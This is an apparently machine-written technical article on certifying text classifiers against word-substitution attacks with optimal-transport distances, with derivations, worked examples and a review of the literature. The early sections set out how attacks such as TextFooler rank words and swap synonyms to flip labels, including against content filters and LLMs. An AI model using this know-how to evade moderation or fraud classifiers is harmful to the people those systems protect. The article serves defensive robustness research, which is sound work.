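# Certifying text classifiers against word substitutions with optimal-transport distances

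## Word-substitution attacks and what a certificate promises

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as positive or negative to a film review, or a topic to a news story. Companies use classifiers to filter spam, detect fraud and moderate content, which gives some people a reason to fool them. In a word-substitution attack, the attacker replaces a few words, one for one, with words of similar meaning, so that the label changes although a human reader would say it should not. A certificate is a proof that no such attack within a stated limit can change the label of a particular text. Researchers have defined this limit as, for example, a list of permitted synonyms or a maximum number of changed words. It could also be a maximum transport distance, which is the smallest average distance that the words of one text must move, in a space where similar words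 lie close together, to match the words of another.

Very small changes can flip a classifier's label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a classifier correctly labelled a film review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports another negative review whose label became positive when "contrived situations" was changed to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

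Large language models have the same weakness. In an illustration from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, an airline's response to delayed flights is described as "thoughtful", and replacing that word with the near-synonym "polite" can change a model's verdict. They also tested real attacks on Vicuna, an older open model. TextBugger, which misspells words as well as swapping them, still succeeded on 41.3% of short film reviews against the best defence they tried.

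### From words to a label

A classifier's first layer converts each word into an embedding, a vector of perhaps 300 numbers. Training places these vectors so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. A neural network then turns the vectors into one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. The simplest model that Jia and colleagues tested averages the word vectors in a review and feeds the average to a small two-layer network. In a review of 100 words, one substitution moves that average by a hundredth of the distance between the old word's vector and the new one's, so replacing a word with a near neighbour changes the network's input very little. The label can still flip if small changes in the input cause large changes in the scores, or if the top two scores were already close.

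The margin is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. A large margin is often not enough to make a prediction safe, because safety depends on how the margin compares with how far word substitutions can move the scores. Jia and colleagues found that in 92% of the reviews where an attack defeated their normally trained model, the model had put more than 70% confidence in the correct label of the original text.

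### The attack as a search

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, needs no access to the classifier's internals. The attacker submits texts and receives labels and confidence scores. To choose which words to change, the attacker deletes each word in turn and records how much the correct label's score drops. The attack leaves function words such as "the" unchanged, because replacing them would break the grammar.

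The attacker starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in an embedding built to bring synonyms together. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word (this measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction). The attacker discards candidates that are the wrong part of speech or that move the whole sentence too far from the original, according to a separate sentence-comparison model. If any of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attacker picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the original label's score most and goes on to the next word.

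This simple greedy search can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. Jin and colleagues further trained BERT, a language model, to classify IMDB film reviews, and the attack cut its accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed 6.1% of the words and needed 1,134 queries per review on average. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. On a set of short film reviews, the attack left BERT with 11.5% accuracy, compared with 68.3% when the same share of words was changed at random.

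### Why testing cannot settle the matter

If TextFooler fails on a review, the review may be safe, or the search may have missed a combination that works. Checking every combination would settle the question, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. If 20 words of a text each have five options (the original and four synonyms), there are 5<sup>20</sup> texts, or about 10<sup>14</sup>. Classifying them all at a million per second would take about three years.

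Jia and colleagues gave each word a synonym list, a fixed set of replacements that the attacker may use. They drew each list from the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding that pushes antonyms apart. With these lists, the median IMDB review had 10<sup>31</sup> variants and the largest had 10<sup>271</sup>.

Giving all neighbouring words the same vector ensures that swapping them cannot change the prediction, but it also removes distinctions the classifier needs. Because a word's neighbours have other neighbours, all the words linked in a chain must share one vector. Jia and colleagues found that this put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a sentiment classifier must tell apart to be useful.

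### What a certificate is

A certificate covers all the texts with a single proof, so there is no need to enumerate them. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to text x, and let d(x, x′) be a distance between two texts. A certificate of radius r proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r. The certified radius of x is the largest r for which a given method can prove this.

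The proof usually shows that no permitted rewording can eliminate the margin. Suppose the scores are 0.62 for "negative" and 0.38 for "positive", a margin of 0.24. If a calculation shows that no permitted rewording moves either score by more than 0.10, then "negative" cannot drop below 0.52 and "positive" cannot rise above 0.48, so the label stays the same. If the calculation can only guarantee a limit of 0.15, the two ranges overlap and there is no certificate.

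The unit of the radius depends on the distance used, and there is no obvious distance for text. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) identifies the lack of a natural distance metric as a basic obstacle to adapting methods from images to language. Wang and colleagues count changed words (the Hamming distance) and reach an average certified radius of 3.51 words on AG News, a collection of news stories. Their radius applies to stories that a language model has already cut down to their most important words, so it doesn't transfer directly to the full text.

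The usual summary for a whole test set is certified accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that the method proves safe at a given radius. Correctness is included because a wrong label can also be stable. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify 38.80% of AG News at an edit distance of one and 13.93% at two, where an edit is an insertion, a deletion or a replacement.

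### Sound, complete, and merely confident

A certification method is sound if every text it certifies is safe, and complete if it certifies every safe text. Exact methods are both, but they do not scale to large networks, so most practical methods guarantee only soundness. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains that a test which flags any input without a certificate may flag a harmless input, but never misses an adversarial one within the radius.

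Some substitutions are neither certified as safe nor known to change the label. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) computes upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest label change. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof gives a lower bound. In one example, the replacement word "timeless" lies between the two bounds, so the method cannot guarantee that it leaves the label unchanged.

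Over a test set, accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that survives every permitted substitution, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. For one model trained on randomly reworded examples of SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, Jia and colleagues measured 68.5% under attack and could certify only 7.7%, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two. They then trained models in a way that made the proof easier. On IMDB, the best of these had 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy, a gap of only 0.8 points, although its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, against 89% for the ordinary model. The published version of the paper reports that accuracy under attack on IMDB was only 12% with ordinary training and 41% with training on reworded examples. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

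Some certificates are sound only with a certain probability. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many random variants of a text and returns the majority label, and a theorem limits how much the vote can shift when an attacker changes the text. Nobody can compute the vote over all variants, so the method estimates it from a sample. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) therefore calls smoothing a "probabilistically" certified defence. Wang and colleagues draw 1,000 variants per text and accept a 5% chance of error for each certificate. That error rate allows for up to 100 false certificates among the 2,000 texts they test in each collection. The 5% is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, not the attacker's success rate. If a text has a false certificate, some permitted substitution may work against it every time.

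### The part that mathematics does not prove

Every certificate combines a region of texts around the input, a method for proving that the classifier gives every text in the region the same label, and a claim that those texts should have the same label. The claim is an unproved assumption about the texts' meaning, made by whoever defined the region.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) is unusually open about its dependence on the user's choice of edits. It certifies decisions about whether two texts are similar, and the user supplies one list of edits that preserve the meaning and another of edits that change it. Both lists are "declared as inputs", and the verification after that is arithmetic. If someone puts a bad synonym on the first list, the arithmetic is still correct, so the verification doesn't catch the mistake.

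Attack papers make the same assumption in another form. Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example as a text that gets a different label while its similarity to the original stays above a threshold. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) starts from the same definition, though its title disputes what such attacks show. The threshold is used in place of a human reader's judgment. Human judges in Jin and colleagues' study mostly gave the altered texts their original labels, but checking a sample gives evidence about typical substitutions, while a certificate covers every text in the region, however unusual.

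The opposite failure is a region that contains almost no texts. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toy text classifier within a ball of radius 10<sup>−4</sup> around the embedded text. On average, dropping one letter from a word moves its vector considerably further than that. Although the ball contains infinitely many points in the embedding space, it probably contains few texts, if any, other than the original. A useful region has to include the rewordings an attacker would try and exclude those that should change the label. The case for transport distances depends on whether they can define such a region.

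### What exists for transport distances

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no published system that certifies a text classifier's label within a transport ball (all texts within a given transport distance of the input). Search terms included Wasserstein distance, the mathematical name for this family of distances, and Word Mover's Distance, the name for its use on texts. The searches could have missed an obscure paper, but recent overviews also discuss other distances. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers edit distance and a variant of it in its discussion of text metrics. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Hamming distance, edit distance and the cosine distance between embeddings of whole texts. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls the edit-distance certificate of Abad Rocamora and colleagues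 a "first step" in applying its approach to language, and *CERT-ED* (2024) obtains edit-distance certificates by randomly deleting words.

Existing papers supply separate parts of a transport-based certificate for text classifiers. For images, *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) certifies labels against attackers who shift pixel intensity across the image, and its authors believed it to be the first certified defence against that kind of attack. For text, *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) uses Word Mover's Distance to keep an attacker's rewordings close to the original. This makes the attack more careful but proves nothing about texts the attacker did not try. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a transport-based score for detecting invented answers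 changes little when the word vectors move a little, but it does not certify a label. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) bounds the average loss when a whole population of inputs shifts by a limited transport distance, but this gives no guarantee for any single input.

For single texts, the closest result is a theorem in *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023). *Text-CRS* ranks each word's synonyms by similarity and measures a substitution by the number of steps along that ranking. In its example, replacing "good" with "excellent" is one step and replacing it with "admirable" is four. The theorem certifies the label against every combination of synonyms whose steps add up to no more than a computed radius. Within that radius, an attacker can make many close substitutions or a few distant ones, as they could under a limit on total movement in embedding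 space. But the steps have no fixed length. Four steps may cover a shorter distance for a word with many close synonyms than for a word with few, so the radius does not translate into a transport distance.

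## How optimal transport measures the difference between two texts

A transport distance measures a substitution by how far apart the two words lie in the embedding, so a given radius allows the same amount of movement whichever words the attacker changes. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, trace the mathematics to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 studied how to move a pile of material into a new shape with the least effort. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed the material from one spot to go to several destinations, which made the problem much easier to solve. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, applied this version to word vectors and called the result the Word Mover's Distance.

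### Weights, plans and costs

Take a text of n words with vectors x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>. Each word gets a weight of 1/n, so the weights add up to 1, and a word that occurs twice has 2/n in total. A second text of m words has vectors y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>m</sub> and weights of 1/m. A transport plan is a table of numbers T<sub>ij</sub>, where T<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of weight that goes from word i of the first text to word j of the second. Moving weight costs the amount moved times the straight-line distance |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>|. The transport distance W is the cost of the cheapest plan:

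W(x, y) = min Σ<sub>i,j</sub> T<sub>ij</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>|

subject to Σ<sub>j</sub> T<sub>ij</sub> = 1/n for every i, Σ<sub>i</sub> T<sub>ij</sub> = 1/m for every j, and T<sub>ij</sub> ≥ 0.

The first constraint makes all the weight leave the first text, and the second makes every word of the second text receive exactly its share. The cost and the constraints are both linear in T, so the problem is a linear programme and standard solvers find the exact minimum.

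Kusner and colleagues compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with two other sentences. They first delete function words, which leaves four words in each sentence, each with a weight of 0.25. The optimal plan for moving the weight from "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" to the Chicago sentence has four moves, which add 0.45, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18 to give a distance of 1.07. The distance from "The band gave a concert in Japan" is 1.63. Neither sentence shares a content word with the Chicago sentence, so counting shared words would make them equally different from it. The texts can also differ in length. "Obama speaks in Illinois" has three content words with a weight of a third each, so the plan has to split the weight of some words, and the distance is 1.30.

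Between texts of equal length, splitting a word's weight among several words never reduces the distance. Peyré and Cuturi prove that one of the optimal plans is always a one-to-one pairing, and *Author Obfuscation using Generalised Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, Dras and McIver, 2018) gives the same result for texts. The distance is then the average movement per word under the best pairing. *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing*, by the same authors (2018), pairs the words of the Chicago sentence with "Chief", "speaks", "media" and "Illinois" and gets an average of 2.816. That is about 2.6 times the 1.07 that Kusner and colleagues report for a very similar pair. A radius means little without the embedding and its scale, because doubling the length of every vector doubles every distance.

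Kusner and colleagues also tested whether texts that are close in this distance tend to share a label. They gave each test text the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and on six of eight collections this produced fewer errors than any of the seven other text representations they tried. The error was 3.5% on newswire stories sorted by topic, but 28.3% on tweets sorted by sentiment, where the best of the other methods did slightly worse. Even the low error rates show only that nearby texts usually share a label, and don't guarantee that they always do.

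### The dual form

The same distance has a second definition that involves no plan. Let φ be a function that assigns a number to every point of the embedding space, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This means that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Take the average of φ over the words of each text and subtract one average from the other. The transport distance is the largest difference that any such function can produce:

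W(x, y) = max<sub>φ</sub> [ (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> φ(x<sub>i</sub>) − (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> φ(y<sub>j</sub>) ].

The tutorial *Optimal transport meets speech* (2026) presents this as the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula. Half of the proof takes one line. For any plan T, the difference between the averages equals Σ T<sub>ij</sub> (φ(x<sub>i</sub>) − φ(y<sub>j</sub>)), and each bracket is at most |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>|, so the difference cannot exceed the cost of the plan. It is harder to prove that some φ makes the difference equal to the minimum cost over all plans.

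The dual form is useful for certificates because φ can be a score for each word, such as how positive it is. If a classifier averages the scores that such a φ gives to a text's words, the scores of two texts within distance r of each other differ by at most r. Any plan gives an upper limit on W, and any φ gives a lower limit.

### What a substitution costs

Suppose an attacker replaces one word in a text of n words, changing its vector from a to b. The other n − 1 words contribute equally to the average of φ over each text, so the two averages differ by (φ(a) − φ(b))/n. This difference is at most |a − b|/n, and the function φ(z) = |z − b| reaches that limit. The distance between the two texts is therefore exactly |a − b|/n.

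The same cancellation works for k substitutions. If b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>k</sub> replace a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>k</sub>, only the removed and inserted words remain in the dual form, and the distance is the cheapest way of pairing them up, divided by n:

W = (1/n) min<sub>σ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> |a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>σ(i)</sub>|,

where σ runs over all one-to-one pairings. This is a derivation from the dual form, not a published theorem about classifiers. The cancellation is easiest to see in the notation of a physics paper, *Infinite variety of thermodynamic speed limits with general activities* (2024), which writes the dual using only the difference between the two distributions. Weight that both texts have in the same place disappears from that difference.

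The cancellation depends on using the 1-Wasserstein distance, in which each move counts in proportion to its length. Suppose a plan moves weight from a to some word c that both texts contain, and moves the weight at c on to b. By the triangle inequality, going straight from a to b is no longer than going through c, so the weight at c can stay where it is. The 2-Wasserstein distance averages squared distances and takes the square root, which favors two short moves over one long one. For example, suppose "fine", "good" and "great" lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and "fine, good" becomes "good, great". Leaving "good" in place and moving "fine" to "great" gives √(4/2), or about 1.41, while moving both words by one unit gives 1. With the 1-Wasserstein distance, both plans give 1. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) uses the 2-Wasserstein distance in some of its Lipschitz bounds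 for attention, the mechanism that combines information across words in most current language models, so the substitution formula does not carry over to those bounds unchanged.

### A five-word example

An example text is "clever plot and sharp dialogue". For illustration, "clever" is 0.4 from "smart", 0.6 from "sharp" and 0.8 from "incisive", and "sharp" is 0.5 from "incisive" and 0.7 from "smart".

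| Changed text | Transport distance | Average when each word is compared with the word in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| smart plot and sharp dialogue | 0.4 / 5 = 0.08 | 0.08 |
| smart plot and incisive dialogue | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| incisive plot and smart dialogue | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 | 1.5 / 5 = 0.30 |
| sharp plot and clever dialogue | 0 | 1.2 / 5 = 0.24 |

In the third row, "incisive" replaces "clever" and "smart" replaces "sharp". The pairing with the smallest total distance matches "clever" with "smart" and "sharp" with "incisive", although the words in each pair are in different positions. The attacker can therefore make both substitutions at a smaller distance than the sum of their separate distances.

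Pairing words across positions can reduce the total distance only if some inserted word is closer to another removed word than to the one it replaced. Otherwise, the transport distance equals the plain average of the per-word distances, and solving the transport problem adds nothing. Many synonym attacks probably fall into this second case, because they choose each replacement from near neighbours of the original word.

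### Dilution by length

If "smart" replaces "clever" in a review of 200 words, the distance is 0.4/200 = 0.002, one fortieth of the value in the five-word text. A radius of 0.08 therefore allows one such swap in the short text and 40 in the long one, or 13 replacements by unrelated words 1.2 away. A reader comparing two certificates with the same radius could easily miss this effect of text length.

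When two texts have the same number of words, multiplying the transport distance by that number removes the effect of length. The product, called the total substitution cost, is the sum of the distances between paired words, using the pairing that makes this sum smallest. Swapping "clever" for "smart" therefore gives a total of 0.4 in a text of any length. Fernandes and colleagues compare this total with the sum from pairing words in a fixed order, which is never smaller.

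The better measure depends on the purpose. The average suits a model that averages its word vectors, because one swap moves that model's input less in a longer text. The total is closer to the usual description of an attacker's effort as a few changed words. It also reflects that one changed word can matter as much to a reader in a long review as in a short one.

*Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2018) was an early paper to use Word Mover's Distance to measure the quality of adversarial texts. Its attack adds noise to the word vectors, guided by the classifier's gradients, and then rounds each altered vector to the nearest real word. In one film review, replacing "cliché" with "TahitiNut" changed the label at a distance of only 0.0317. In another, changing the closing rating from "4/10" to "7/10" flipped the label at 0.0089, the smallest distance among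 the paper's nine examples. Judging from the share of words changed, the reviews had about 200 and 370 words. Multiplying each distance by the review's length gives the total distance between the original and replacement words, roughly 6.3 for the first review and 3.3 for the second. The second edit has the lower total even though it changes the reviewer's stated verdict.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments the distance is closely related to the share of words changed. In their nine examples, the distances range from 0.0089 to 0.9414, a factor of more than 100, but dividing each by the share of words changed gives an average movement of between 3.3 and 8.2 per changed word. Most of the variation therefore comes from the share of words changed rather than how far each one moved. Gong and colleagues expected the distance to be more useful once attacks also inserted and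 deleted words.

Changing a text's length changes every word's weight. If one word is deleted from a text of n words, the transport plan spreads its weight of 1/n evenly over the remaining n − 1 words. The distance between the two texts is therefore the deleted word's average distance to the others, divided by n. Repeating a whole text gives a distance of zero, because "good film good film" puts the same weight on the same two vectors as "good film".

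### Word order

The distance between "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" is zero because they contain the same five words, so a transport plan can match each word with its copy and move nothing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Matching Natural Language Sentences with Hierarchical Sentence Factorization*, make the same point with "Tom is chasing Jerry" and "Jerry is chasing Tom". Embeddings that depend on the surrounding words help only partly. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) explains that in some models, including BERT, a word's vectors in different contexts still resemble one another.

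This is a problem even if the attacker may only substitute words. For example, the attacker could change the second word from "dog" to "cat" and the fifth from "cat" to "dog". Either substitution alone would give a positive distance, but together they give a distance of zero. A synonym list would probably exclude both, since "dog" and "cat" are not synonyms.

A score F has Lipschitz constant L if |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L · W(x, x′) for all texts x and x′. When W(x, x′) is zero, the two scores must be equal, so a classifier that scores two orderings of the same words differently has no finite Lipschitz constant in this distance. Methods that do not use Lipschitz constants have the same problem, because a ball of radius zero around "the dog chased the cat" contains all 60 distinct orderings of its words. If the classifier gives any of them a different label, the sentence cannot be certified at any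 radius.

Some classifiers, such as the word-averaging model that Jia and colleagues tested, ignore word order, so the failure is harmless for them. Even without word order, word counts are enough to identify a text's topic, and often its author, with considerable accuracy, as Fernandes and colleagues point out. Castin and colleagues note that basic self-attention also treats its input as unordered. However, transformer models typically add information about position to the word vectors (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*), so reordering the words can change their output.

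### Charging for a change of position

The obvious fix is to penalise moving a word to another place in the text. In 2015, Kusner and colleagues suggested a similar penalty for matching words from different sections of two documents, such as the introduction of one paper and the methods section of another. Liu and colleagues first rearrange sentences into a standard form, so that active and passive versions line up, and then penalise matches between words in distant positions. *Structured Optimal Transport* (2017) adds grammatical structure, because the ordinary distance may match words across noun-phrase boundaries. Castin and colleagues use the strictest version in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, attaching a position to each vector and forbidding weight from changing position.

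A simple position-aware distance adds a charge λ for each place moved. Matching the word at place i of one text with the word at place j of the other then costs

|x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>| + λ |i − j|.

With any positive λ, two texts are at distance zero only if they have the same vector in every place. A single substitution still gives a distance of |a − b|/n, because the new word occupies the old word's place. Suppose, again for illustration, that "dog" and "cat" are 0.6 apart and λ is 0.1. The two nouns are three places apart in the example sentence, so moving each to its copy adds 0.3, for a total of 0.6 and, after dividing by n, a distance of 0.12. Keeping both in place and changing each into the other totals 1.2, a distance of 0.24. The optimal plan therefore moves the words if λ is below 0.2 and leaves them in place if λ is higher.

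Once λ is large enough, staying in place is the best plan for every pair of texts of equal length. The proof is short. Let D be the largest distance between any two word vectors in the vocabulary, and let λ be at least D. Weight that stays at place i costs |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>| per unit, which is at most D. Weight that leaves place i travels at least one place and so costs at least λ per unit, which is at least D. Staying is therefore never more expensive than leaving, for any word or any fraction of its weight. If all the weight stays, every place in the second text receives exactly the weight it needs, so this plan is allowed and no other is cheaper. The position-aware distance W<sub>λ</sub> is then

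W<sub>λ</sub>(x, y) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|.

No smaller threshold works for every text. If the two words with the largest word distance, D, are adjacent and the attacker swaps them, the transport cost per word is λ for moving each one place and D for keeping each in place.

When an attacker can only substitute words and the penalty for matching words in different positions is large enough, the optimal transport plan matches each word to the one in the same position. The distance between the texts is then an average of per-word distances, which can be defined without optimal transport. A limit on the total distance likewise becomes an amount of change that the attacker can divide among the words. This limit differs from a synonym list or a cap on the number of changed words only because it uses distances in the embedding.

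For texts of equal length, the plain transport distance is never larger than the position-aware distance, which is never larger than the plain average. At a given radius, the plain transport ball therefore contains all the texts in the other two regions, so a certificate for it covers them too. The additional texts are reorderings of the words and combinations of substitutions for which matching words across positions gives a smaller distance than matching them position by position. Covering these texts is useful if they should keep their label, but otherwise it makes the certificate harder or impossible to obtain, as in the example of the dog and the cat.

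A large λ also removes most of transport's advantage in handling insertions. Adding one word at the start of a text shifts every later word by one place. If λ is small, the average transport cost is roughly λ. If λ is at least D, the lowest-cost plan generally keeps the weight in place and compares each word with its old neighbour, so a single insertion can produce about as large a distance as rewriting the whole text. A position penalty large enough to make word order matter is therefore a poor choice for attacks that change a text's length.

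### Computing the distance without breaking a proof

For a general pair of texts, Kusner and colleagues give the running time of the best exact solvers as proportional to p<sup>3</sup> log p, where p is the number of distinct words. Pure substitution takes much less computation because only the changed words enter the formula. Ten substitutions in a 200-word review require pairing only ten words with ten others. When λ is at least D, a simple sum is enough.

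Faster methods give approximate answers. One is Sinkhorn's algorithm, which Peyré and Cuturi describe at length. It adds a term that favours spreading the weight out, then rescales the rows and columns of the plan in turn until they have the right totals. The finished plan satisfies all the constraints, so its movement cost is never below the true distance. If the algorithm stops early, the totals may be slightly wrong and the result could be too high or too low.

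Kusner and colleagues provide two estimates that take less computation and never exceed the true distance. The first is the distance between the average word vectors of the two texts. It is exact for one substitution, which moves the average by |a − b|/n, and it is zero for "the dog chased the cat" and its reversal, as is the transport distance. The second drops one of the two constraints, so that every word moves to the nearest word in the other text, even if several words move to the same one. Doing this in both directions and taking the larger result gives an estimate that is usually very close to the exact distance. When they searched for the nearest documents, this estimate ruled out up to 95% of the documents in some collections without an exact calculation.

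A search can use an estimate that is usually close, but a proof requires knowing whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose "clever plot and sharp dialogue" has a certified radius of 0.14, and an attacker replaces "clever" with "incisive". The true distance is 0.8/5 = 0.16, so the certificate does not apply. With one constraint dropped, however, "clever" can move to "sharp", which is still in the text and only 0.6 away. The estimate then falls to 0.12, and the new text wrongly appears to be certified. An estimate can prove that a text lies inside the certified region only if it is at least as large as the true distance. The transport cost of any valid plan is at least that large, including the plan that matches each word to the word in the same position.

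Proving the certificate requires the opposite error, an estimate that never exceeds the true distance. Every text within distance r then also has an estimate of at most r, so a proof that covers all texts with such estimates covers the whole transport ball. It may also cover texts outside the ball if that makes the calculation easier. The distance between average vectors is one such estimate. If a word-averaging classifier gives the same label for every average vector within r of the original one, it gives that label to every text in the transport ball of radius r. If an estimate can exceed the true distance, the set it defines might leave out some texts in the ball, and the proof would not cover them.

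## Guarantees for one text and guarantees for a population of texts

A transport ball around a review contains rewordings of that one review. In much of the literature on robustness, the Wasserstein distance instead measures how far whole texts or images must move to turn one population into another, so the ball contains populations. A proof about such a ball limits the average loss over a population but does not protect any particular text, though it is easy to mistake for a certificate that does.

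### Moving words and moving texts

The population version belongs to a field called Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) present the field as an answer to a sampling problem. A company can train and test a classifier only on the reviews it has, and future reviews will differ somewhat. If it picks the classifier that does best on its sample, that classifier usually does worse on future reviews, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The remedy is to pick the classifier with the lowest average loss on the worst population within a distance ε of the sample. Kuhn and colleagues use ε to allow for sampling error, but it can also serve as an attacker's budget.

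Both versions use the same formula, with texts taking the place of words. In a population of N texts, each text has a weight of 1/N, and moving weight costs the distance between texts, which can itself be the transport distance W between their words. If a plan S moves an amount S<sub>ij</sub> from text x<sub>i</sub> of population P to text x′<sub>j</sub> of population Q, the distance between the populations is

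W<sub>pop</sub>(P, Q) = min Σ<sub>i,j</sub> S<sub>ij</sub> W(x<sub>i</sub>, x′<sub>j</sub>).

Replacing "clever" with "smart" in "clever plot and sharp dialogue" moved that text by 0.08. If the text is one of 1,000 in a population, the same swap moves the population by 0.00008.

*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (Akman, Saldi and Yüksel, 2026) nests one Wasserstein distance inside another. It represents a sequence as a distribution that puts equal weight on each pair of a position and a vector, and compares sequences with a position-aware 2-Wasserstein distance. That distance is the ground distance for a 1-Wasserstein distance between populations of training examples, each consisting of an input and its target output. The results concern the training loss of transformers and do not certify a classifier's labels.

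### The population guarantee

Let a plan move weight only between texts with the same correct label, and suppose that the loss ℓ has Lipschitz constant L in the transport distance W. For every population Q within ε of P,

average loss on Q ≤ average loss on P + Lε.

The proof repeats the one-line argument for the dual form, with texts in place of words. For the optimal plan S from P to Q, the difference between the two average losses is Σ S<sub>ij</sub> (ℓ(x′<sub>j</sub>) − ℓ(x<sub>i</sub>)), which is at most L times the cost of the plan and therefore at most Lε. Kuhn and colleagues get the same inequality by taking φ = ℓ/L.

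For example, if the average loss is 0.10, L is 2 and ε is 0.02, no population within the budget has an average loss above 0.14. How useful this bound is depends on L. The constant that Akman and colleagues derive grows exponentially with the number of layers, because it contains a factor of at least √2 per layer. These factors multiply to at least 64 for 12 layers and at least 4,096 for 24.

Bounding the error rate takes one more step, because a text's error can jump from 0 to 1 when its predicted label changes, however small the movement. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, changes gradually. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. When the classifier gets a text wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average cross-entropy over a population is 0.14, the classifier therefore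 gets at most 0.14/0.69, or about 20%, of the texts wrong.

### One budget for the whole population

Suppose a company has 1,000 reviews and a guarantee for an average budget of 0.02 per review. The classifier labels the 200 most fragile reviews correctly, but each is at distance 0.1 from a text that it labels wrongly. All the other correctly labelled reviews are further from such a text. The attacker can move the reviews a total distance of 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. Changing the 200 fragile reviews uses all of it, since 200 × 0.1 = 20, and raises the error rate by 20 percentage points while the other 800 reviews stay unchanged.

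This is consistent with the guarantee. Since no correctly classified review is closer than 0.1 to a label change, each unit of movement can add at most 10 units of error, and the bound permits an increase of 10 × 0.02, or exactly 20 points. The bound is as tight as possible, but it does not protect any individual review among the 200.

The budget also barely limits changes to any single review. Replacing every word of a review with an unrelated word at distance 1.2 uses about 1.2 of the budget, so the attacker could completely rewrite 16 reviews and have some left.

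The population guarantee gets closer to a certificate when large movements are weighted more heavily. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) compare budgets of order 1, 2 and infinity. Order 1 limits the average movement, order 2 limits the square root of the average squared movement, and order infinity limits the largest movement. Their experiments use images, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of their networks classified 84.59% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table shows the three budgets applied to the 1,000 reviews. It also gives the lowest accuracy that Le and colleagues reached on that network, with a separate budget of 8/255 of the pixel range.

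| Order of the budget | Fragile reviews an attacker can flip with a budget of 0.02 | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 12.89% |
| 2 | 40 | 25.19% |
| infinity | 0 | 55.54% |

With order infinity, no text may move further than ε, so the worst-case accuracy is the share of texts that are classified correctly and stay so under any movement of up to ε. With order 1, only the average movement is limited, so the attacker can leave robust texts unchanged and move easily misclassified ones further than ε.

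### From certified radii to a population bound

A population guarantee says nothing about individual texts, but certificates for individual texts do give a population guarantee. Let r<sub>i</sub> be the certified radius of text i, with r<sub>i</sub> = 0 if the text has a wrong label or no certificate. To give the wrong label to some weight from text i, an attacker must move that weight at least r<sub>i</sub>. If w<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of text i's weight that ends up with a wrong label, then

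worst-case error ≤ max (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub> ≤ Nε and 0 ≤ w<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1.

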